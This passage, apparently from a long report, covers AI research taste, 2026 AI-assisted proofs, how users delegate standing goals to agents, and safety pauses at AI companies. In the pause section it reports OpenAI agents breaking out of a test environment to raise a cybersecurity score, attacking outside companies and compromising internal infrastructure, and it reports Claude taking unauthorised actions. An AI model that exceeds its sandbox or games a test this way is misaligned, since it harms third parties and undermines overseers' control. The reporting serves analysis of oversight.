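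Counting text probably understates planning. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI also says that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so the small share also seems to reflect that people make these decisions.

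That may be hard to sustain. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, partly because they had more computing power. If agents let a researcher run ten times as many experiments, she also has to choose and interpret that many more, unless she leaves some of that work to the agents.

Some users already get useful suggestions from AI about what to study next. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had Gemini run a small experiment on how well AI models write detective fiction. She said the newest Gemini models sometimes suggest follow-ups she hadn't thought of, though she still decides whether to pursue them.

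### Tests of research taste

By August, Claude Opus 5 had matched expert humans at research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, on tasks where the outcome can show which choice was right. The TasteVal results that impressed Clark in October also came from tasks that were easy to check.

Opus 5 did much worse on a test without checkable outcomes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an older Claude model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart.

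Other researchers preferred the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same one 60% of the time, and Opus 5 was close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than guessing.

The human score is less impressive than it looks, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which people were most likely to agree. Without that filtering, and before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. If experts agree so little on which proposal is better, it's hard to define superhuman taste in this field and even harder to train a model to have it.

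Training a model to judge research ideas is easier where there is a record of which ideas worked. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from AI research and the benchmark scores each idea later achieved. Small language models initially picked the better idea only 30% of the time, but did much better after training on such pairs. This helps explain why Opus 5 matched experts on P-Zero's tasks but did so badly on *TASTE*. Nobody has a similar record for proposals about the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet.

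The broadest test covers 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, from January 2024 to March 2026. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about advances that became public after the models' training data ended. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six.

| Question | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
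|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods will make the advance possible? | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will the advance happen by a given date? | 49% correct | 57% by always answering no |
| How could someone achieve it? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked |
| When will it become public? | 9.5 months too late on average | Within three months of the true date 15% of the time |

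One question was whether a new type of opioid drug would strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated such a specific finding as unlikely by December 2025 and estimated November 2029, but the finding came out in December 2025.

The yes-or-no score is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which that data could have included. The questions may be too narrow for a model to answer correctly even when its training data included the finding. An expert might also struggle to predict whether a specific result will appear by a certain month, and a researcher doesn't need that skill to choose a good project.

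GPT-5.4 is also well behind today's best models, but the trend among the older models is informative. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, scores for the specificity of the proposed methods rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while scores for similarity to the method that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. The models improved much more at writing detailed plans than at finding the one scientists ended up using.

### Who chose the problems behind the 2026 proofs

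Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, had wanted to solve it for years. He called it his dream after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge also chose the approach. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

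The work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. So a person supplied the question and direction, AI did much of the hardest mathematics, and software did nearly all the checking.

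It's harder to tell who supplied the direction for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September. Thousands of agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. The proof uses forcing, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid until the equations break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent months using the same approach with Alpöge. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), he accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem and copying their method after word of their work spread, and OpenAI denied having any access to their work. The dispute matters for forecasts as well as for credit, because choosing forcing was perhaps the most important decision in the project, and it is unclear whether someone at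 OpenAI or the agents made it. If the agents chose it themselves from all the possible approaches, they showed considerable judgment.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October seems to have needed the least human help. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that for some problems, no method is much faster than trying nearly every possible answer. OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16, and Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for its own refutation on the same day, with no human input.

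Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent group that will examine and explain OpenAI's proof, so people still have a role after the computer check. But the most important human contribution came 27 years earlier, when Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the question. Hundreds of later papers relied on the hypothesis, so any system could have identified it from the literature as worth working on.

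Outsiders often can't tell how a company chose the problems its models worked on. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, and readers need to know how many other problems its models tried and who picked them. OpenAI's mathematics advisory panel has recommended that AI companies publish information on how they choose tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

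A less famous result from August comes closer to AI choosing its own question. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound, a related result that Sumner hadn't asked for. Anthropic says Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going".

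Something similar happened when Claude Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. It first concluded that no further improvement was possible, and tried more creative approaches only after a researcher asked for "genuinely novel ideas", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. After three days and at a cost of about $100,000, it had found an attack 200 to 800 times better than the best one known.

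In both cases, the model gave up too early and the human mainly contributed persistence. Judging whether a problem is worth more effort is part of choosing questions. GPT-5.4 showed a similar bias when it predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did.

Companies could partly fix this with a program that sends "keep going" every few hours. But a system that never abandons a problem would also spend $100,000 on hopeless ones. To run its own research, it has to identify which problems to abandon, and a few published successes can't show how well it does that.

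### Solving problems and understanding them

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

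The mathematicians argue that anyone who solved a famous problem had almost always found a new way of thinking, which others then studied, simplified and used elsewhere. In their statement, printed in full in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they also say that people train in a field partly so that they can come up with new questions. If AI can solve a problem without producing that understanding, the solution no longer shows that anyone is better placed to ask the next question.

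This is a good reason not to measure AI's research taste by the number of problems it has solved. AI may still have taste, since a model might understand its proof in a way that people don't yet. But the evidence for that would have to be new questions it generates, and the best-known results of 2026 are solutions to existing problems.

The loss of understanding may be temporary. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

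Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. If he is right, mathematicians can make good use of AI's results, but people will still have to interpret them and may be the ones who see what to ask next.

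Impagliazzo is less confident that this role will last. He told AFP that AI now seems likely to do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain "until next year, when AI progresses further". In the same interview, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi thought that people could still shape the frontier of research. Neither could point to much evidence, because few people have asked AI to set the direction of a field.

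### From mathematics to the laboratory

Failed attempts at a proof take little time. If each of Claude's 650 failed ideas for the Riemann hypothesis had been a week-long experiment, one laboratory would have needed more than 12 years to run them one after another.

Checking is also far more reliable in mathematics. By November, Anthropic had published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem in theoretical computer science, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic noted that no human mathematician had checked the proof, but two separate programs had checked its logic. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

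Experiments, by contrast, often give the wrong answer even when nobody makes a mistake. In an invented example, a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and finds an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. The system gets 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so only 64% of its discoveries are real. If it bases each new study on its last discovery, the chance that five discoveries in a row are real is about 11% (0.64^5).

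If the system has better taste, so that half of the hypotheses it tests are true, it gets 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones. About 94% of its discoveries are then real, and the chance of five real ones in a row rises to 74%. In mathematics, poor taste mostly wastes effort, but in a noisy field it also fills the system's records with false findings, which then mislead it about what to study next.

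The system could repeat each experiment before relying on the result. In the first example, a second round would leave about 64 true discoveries and two false ones, so 97% would be real. This is more practical in some fields than in others. An AI company can often repeat a small training run overnight, though a large one may cost too much to repeat. A second clinical trial can take years, and economists can't repeat a financial crisis to check a finding about its effects.

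Repetition also doesn't help if the system misreads what it finds, as the agent did in Fujimura's wetlands study. Lean would have rejected an error like that in mathematics, but in social science a reviewer has to notice it and also judge whether what the agent measured was worth measuring.

The proofs of 2026 are therefore better evidence about AI research than about medicine or economics. Experiments on AI models are noisier than proofs, but most produce a score within hours or days, so a model can learn from thousands of them which ideas tend to work. In fields where results take years, AI will have much less to learn from, and people will find it harder to judge its choices.

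## How fast people are handing AI standing goals

In everyday work, as in research, a person usually decides what AI should do and when it should start. Users delegate much longer tasks than they did a year ago, and the number of users who delegate is growing very fast. Standing goals seem rarer and mostly narrow, such as watching an inbox, but the main studies of AI use don't count them.

### What an agent needs to keep going

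To pursue a standing goal, an agent has to remember its earlier work and start new work without a prompt. Agents need context, tools and persistence to complete meaningful work, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers how companies use OpenAI's products.

An agent gets part of its context from memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long runs Codex summarises the relevant information and discards the rest, according to OpenAI's documentation. This lets the agent continue for many more steps, though the summary may leave out something that matters later. Users can also save facts for later sessions and store the instructions for a recurring job as a "skill" so they don't have to repeat them.

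The agent also needs a trigger, such as a timer or an incoming email. Some agents run "heartbeat checks", waking at regular intervals to see whether anything needs attention.

A goal command keeps an agent working when it would normally hand control back to the user. The agent may also start other agents to do parts of the job. This gets a large job done sooner but doesn't make the goal last longer, since a hundred agents can all be working on one request.

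Even with all these features, an agent has a standing goal only if its aim is broad enough for it to set its own tasks.

### Goal commands and recurring work

OpenAI added a goal command to Codex on April 30, 2026. Until then, a developer with a long job had to decide at each stage whether Codex should continue and what it should do next, according to *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (2026). With the command, Codex works until it reaches the goal, it uses up its budget of tokens (the units of text that models read and write), or the developer intervenes.

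The text of the goal is both the first prompt and the test of whether the work is finished. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends a measurable outcome and evidence the user can inspect, such as a benchmark result. Codex should also have enough background to "verify progress rather than merely narrate it".

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar command. After each turn, a small, fast model checks whether Claude has met the user's condition, and if not, Claude starts another turn. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the goal clears when Claude meets the condition, when the checking model judges it impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix.

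With both products, the agent chooses its own next step toward a goal, but the goal has a defined end, so this is still a delegated task, even if it runs all night. The pharmacist's goal, to "keep finding out whether this drug harms people, and why", has no defined end, so Claude Code's checking model might reasonably classify it as impossible to satisfy and drop it. She could ask for a comparison with three older drugs instead, but the agent would stop after the third.

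One of Anthropic's example goals is working through a backlog of reported software problems. The goal clears once Claude has dealt with the backlog, so somebody has to set it again to cover new problems as users report them.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI sells for office tasks, can handle recurring jobs. OpenAI's finance team uses it and Codex to turn scattered campaign data into weekly recommendations for marketing spending. As OpenAI describes it, this is a repeated task, because the question stays the same each week even though the advice may change.

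Some Anthropic employees have given AI agents something closer to a standing goal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that even nontechnical employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings. The agent sends each list without being asked and decides which messages belong on it. But it has few kinds of task to choose from, and the employee still does most of what is on the list.

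### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on supervision. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. In Claude Code, they timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

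The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users gave Claude different work.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action. New users turned this requirement off completely in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in more than 40%. These are shares of sessions, not of individual actions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to watch Claude work and interrupt when they see a problem, instead of checking each step in advance.

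The API data cover a wider range of uses. In a sample of almost a million actions, Claude judged that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also scored groups of similar actions for independence from 1 to 10, giving heartbeat checks on computer systems 8.0, cryptocurrency trading 7.7 and monitoring email for urgent messages 7.5. All three could serve standing goals, but the researchers saw each action separately and couldn't tell how long an agent had been pursuing an aim or whether the trades were real.

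These data predate the goal commands, so people may now let agents run for much longer. OpenAI's main study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), is more recent. It found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The table compares three groups of users in June.

| Measure | Personal accounts | Outside organisations | OpenAI staff |
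|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the previous 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex users are giving it longer tasks. In a sample of personal users, the share who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated the task lengths, and OpenAI treats those estimates as directional. The figures reflect what users asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded. Fewer than 1% of personal account holders used Codex at all, so fewer than about 0.3% of account holders gave it a task that long.

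Companies differ widely too. The gap in tokens per user between the top 10% of OpenAI's business customers and those in the middle grew from 2.6-fold in January to 8.3-fold in June. Use is also spreading beyond programmers. The number of weekly Codex users in companies' legal departments grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold among engineers. A 108-fold increase usually means hardly anyone was using the product at the start.

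Chat has changed much less. PPC Land reports that in 53% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, people worked with Claude instead of handing it the whole task, up from 52% the previous November. Agent use can grow fast while chat changes little, since people may take the tasks they want to delegate to a different product.

### Why the figures miss standing goals

In the latest edition of its Economic Index, from June, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, which includes single requests such as "Translate this document." A rise in automated use could therefore come entirely from such requests.

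The same edition scores Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, based on how many decisions the user leaves to it. Claude has more autonomy when it designs a website than when it translates a letter. But the score doesn't measure whether an agent has a standing goal, so an agent that has watched an inbox for a year could score lower than one that designed a website from a single prompt.

OpenAI's study, by Johnston and colleagues, measures how long agents run, but it leaves out runs that aren't interactive, such as those that a script starts. It also removes any gap of more than 30 minutes, because the agent is usually waiting for the user. An agent that runs briefly every hour to check for new orders would probably appear in the data as a few minutes of work, if it appeared at all.

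The academic paper *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) tries to measure commitment more directly. It separates what AI can do, what products make available, what workers use and what they hand over. Its data come from the descriptions people write when they set up agents on GitHub. Someone who configures an agent has built it into how a job gets done, which is a bigger step than trying a chatbot once. Still, many configured agents presumably run only when a person calls them.

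AI companies could measure the use of standing goals as the share of their agents' completed tasks that no person requested or scheduled. They'd have to decide when a step counts as a task, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have models that classify work by its purpose and length.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect more autonomy from agents, but neither gives a date. Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common, and OpenAI believes its own staff's heavy use of agents reflects the future of work.

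In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data from May and June 2026, more than a third of about 9,700 respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so they aren't typical workers. They were also predicting AI's ability, and people may not hand over everything it can do.

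Most of the dated forecasts about adoption come from Gartner, a research and consulting firm. They count very different things.

| Deadline | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% will demote or retire autonomous agents | Companies that find governance failures after putting agents to work |
| End of 2027 | More than 40% will be cancelled | Projects to build or introduce agents |
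| 2028 | Around 150,000 at a large company | Agents in use |
| 2028 | 70% will abandon agent systems that a supplier's engineers built for them | Companies |
| End of 2030 | More than 10 billion will "clog public services" | Autonomous agents that people, companies and governments create |

Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) points out that the first forecast doesn't mean companies will switch off 40% of their agents. A company with thousands of agents could presumably count towards the 40% by reducing the powers of just one. The forecast of cancelled projects is also compatible with rapid growth, because a company can cancel four projects out of ten and expand the other six.

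Gartner made the cancellation forecast in 2025. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché i progetti con gli agenti IA falliscono* reports that Gartner analyst Anushree Verma thought most projects at the time were experiments driven by hype, and that many suppliers had merely relabelled chatbots as agents. Cancelling a project built on a relabelled chatbot would be weak evidence about whether people want real agents.

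The 70% forecast covers only agents bought from a supplier that sends its own engineers to build the system. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* cites fast-growing costs and companies' inability to develop the systems once the contract ends. Those companies might then build their own agents.

InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) gives about 15 agents per company in 2025 as the starting point for the forecast of 150,000. That is a 10,000-fold increase in three years, or a doubling every 2.7 months. The number of Codex users doubled slightly faster than that in the first half of 2026, so the pace isn't absurd, but keeping it up for three years would be remarkable. A company with 50,000 employees would end up with three agents per employee.

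Gartner sorts agents into four levels of autonomy, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントの約半数が"戦力外"になる」 なぜ企業は使いこなせない？* At the first level, an agent reads documents and summarizes them for the person who asked. At the second, it suggests actions for people to carry out. At the third, it acts after a person approves, and at the fourth, it acts by itself within set limits while people review exceptions and logs. If the 150,000 agents include every level, many will be in prompted use. Gartner's Max Goss expects people to stay involved over the next two years, mainly for security and governance.

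Gartner's forecast for 2030 comes closest to describing standing goals. According to IT-Online's *These are Gartner’s top strategic predictions* (2026), Gartner expects these agents to find opportunities, check whether their users are eligible and submit the requests. An agent that notices a new housing grant and applies for it has set its own task. Ten billion agents would outnumber people, but Gartner includes agents that belong to companies and governments, and one person could have several.

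Sandle (2026), a science journalist, predicts in *Fully autonomous AI hits reality* that tighter controls and selective automation may define the next phase of AI more than complete autonomy will. This fits the products on sale, whose makers have mostly added ways for them to run longer within limits the user sets.

### How errors add up

Small error rates compound over a long run, as in the earlier example of a 20-step project. If steps are independent and each succeeds 99% of the time, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

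Checking can produce the same improvement without a better model. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a check catches a share *c* of its errors, and the agent then gets one more try. The chance that a step ends up right is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

With *p* at 99%, the results over 100 steps are as follows.

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
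|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

Adding a check that catches nine errors in ten therefore helps about as much as using an agent that makes a tenth as many. This is why both goal commands work best with tests a computer can run.

The formula optimistically assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first and that the check never rejects good work. An agent that has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again, and a checking model may misunderstand it in the same way.

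Anthropic's estimates of how often Claude succeeded in ordinary use in November 2025 suggest that correction helps a lot. Through the API, where a task is often a single request, Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where people can correct Claude as it goes, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% at about 19 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. People may also bring different tasks to the two products, so correction might not explain the whole gap. Claude's success rates have presumably improved since then.

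Standing goals make errors harder to avoid because the agent keeps taking steps indefinitely. An agent that takes 100 steps a day and gets each one right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through a day without an error, but only a 5% chance of getting through a 30-day month. If a check catches 90% of its errors and the agent can retry those steps, the monthly chance rises to 74%.

Most of those errors might be harmless. If an agent files an email in the wrong folder, somebody can move it. Actions that nobody can undo matter more. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions across its API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 3,000 steps a month would take about 24 irreversible ones. A person could approve those, less than one a day, and let the other steps go ahead. The number depends heavily on the job, since almost half the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software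 engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that answers customers' letters would need approval far more often.

### What could make the shift fast

People at AI companies changed their habits quickly once agents were good enough. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The company ran training sessions at the time and puts no limit on how much AI its staff can use.

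Johnston and colleagues write that outside organisations' use of Codex in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025. By April 2026, four to nine months later, Codex had become the main AI tool in most of OpenAI's departments. If outside organisations moved at the same speed, they would reach that point between October 2026 and March 2027. Most will probably take longer, because they pay for what they use and have fewer people who can teach their colleagues. This estimate is also for the use of AI on delegated tasks, not standing goals.

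Product design could speed up the move to standing goals even without better models. When people write a blog post with Claude, the median chat has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code even when the researchers compared conversations that used the same model. An assistant that lets users enter a goal and set a timer might therefore change their habits more than a smarter chatbot would.

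Another reason to hand more work to agents is that they lose time waiting for people. An agent with a standing goal can go on to its next task while its user is asleep. At Anthropic, agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If they never had to wait, they could do up to five times as much work in the same time.

Cheaper AI would help people give agents standing goals, but perhaps less than it seems. An agent that runs all day costs 24 times as much as one that runs for an hour, so the hourly price would have to fall by about 96% to keep the bill the same. The bill is also hard to predict, because the agent decides how many steps to take and how often to retry. Companies already cite cost as a reason for cancelling AI projects in which people choose most of the tasks.

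### What could keep it slow

Agents already produce more than people can comfortably read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that in August the company's agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. For nontechnical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. If those agents stopped waiting for people and produced five times as much, reading each week's output would take two and a half working weeks.

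Nobody will do that, so people will have to read samples or rely on other agents' summaries. Anthropic's staff have started to do this. The share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, has risen from 10% to 22%. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) that he gets more done with agents but that managing them can keep him up at night.

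An idle agent may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Agents doing tasks nobody needs would waste money and their users' attention.

Goals are also hard to write down. OpenAI says agents spread more slowly outside software because many office tasks are difficult to specify and have no clear test of success. This is a bigger problem for a standing goal than for a single task. A sales manager who asks for one letter to an unhappy customer can read it before it goes out, but if she tells an agent to keep customers happy, it may give them all discounts, and she may not find out until the end of the month.

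Gartner recommends that companies decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's behaviour and make sure they can stop the agent and reverse its actions. In April 2026, according to Exame, only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for their agents. A company can leave these questions unsettled if its agent only summarises documents, but it would be reckless to do so if the agent can spend money.

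*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 people in the United States about tasks at home and at work. In their written answers, respondents tended to prefer that AI do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final say, which a standing goal can still allow. They were more willing to automate a task if they trusted the AI, had already used it for that task or expected to save money, and less willing if they feared losing something they found fulfilling.

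Better models may not remove the discomfort. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), researchers had 20 university students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students were dissatisfied because the agent did things they wouldn't have authorised, not because it made mistakes. An agent with a standing goal is bound to do things its user didn't specifically request, and a more capable agent will think of more of them.

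Most of the students were new to delegating, and Claude Code's users approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. But those users chose a coding tool, can see what the agent is doing and can usually undo its actions. People may take much longer to become as relaxed about an agent that, for example, writes to their landlord.

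## Pauses, incidents and rules that could delay it

Forecasts that AI will do research without people in 2027 mostly assume that nobody slows down on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for weeks at a time. More short pauses seem likely, but they would probably delay the forecast dates by only days or weeks. A delay of a year or more would almost certainly need governments to hold back every leading company.

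The size of a delay depends on what a company must stop doing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal for mandatory waiting periods, distinguishes between blocking the training of later models, blocking a company's own use of a new model, and blocking its release to the public. Blocking training or internal use can slow AI research directly, while blocking public release mainly affects people outside the company.

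### OpenAI's pause in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

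OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, though some of it had to wait for stronger controls.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

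Researchers had evidently found other uses for the chips. The restrictions may still have hindered research, since researchers may learn little about the strongest model from an experiment on a weaker one. But OpenAI began releasing Astra around the start of September, about six weeks after the shutdown.

The new safeguards may delay research more than the pause did, because they are permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power agents use, according to The Rundown AI. With a fixed supply of chips, those agents could then do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2). Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

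After Claude took unauthorised actions that summer, Anthropic paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic's next slowdown was a planned delay of at least six weeks, which moved the pretraining of its upcoming model from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will delay longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

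Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

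The AI Futures Project ran most of these measures through its model. The table gives the median delays from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The last row is an inference from how the hold works.

| Measure | What it holds up | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Training of one model | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Internal use | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
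| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Internal use | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Hold on general releases | Public use | Probably little or none to SAR |

The project's median forecasts for SAR range from May to November 2027, so a 60- to 90-day wait would move them to roughly July 2027 to January 2028. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

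### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's competitive position, but it has much less effect on when AI becomes dangerous, because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its smaller-scale research continues.

During the delay, researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and data to use when the run starts, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. The chips can also do other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might use the pause for the later stages of training on models it had already pretrained.

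The company mainly loses the new model's help with research, which arrives up to six weeks late. Losing two or three days out of 42 would mean research ran 5 to 7% slower for those six weeks. That seems reasonable if the existing models are nearly as useful to researchers as the new one.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that researchers also learn from a big run which of their small-scale ideas still work at full size, and they will now learn this later. The estimate also covers only the training delay. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, which could slow its capabilities research for much longer than six weeks.

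### Why a short wait can matter more

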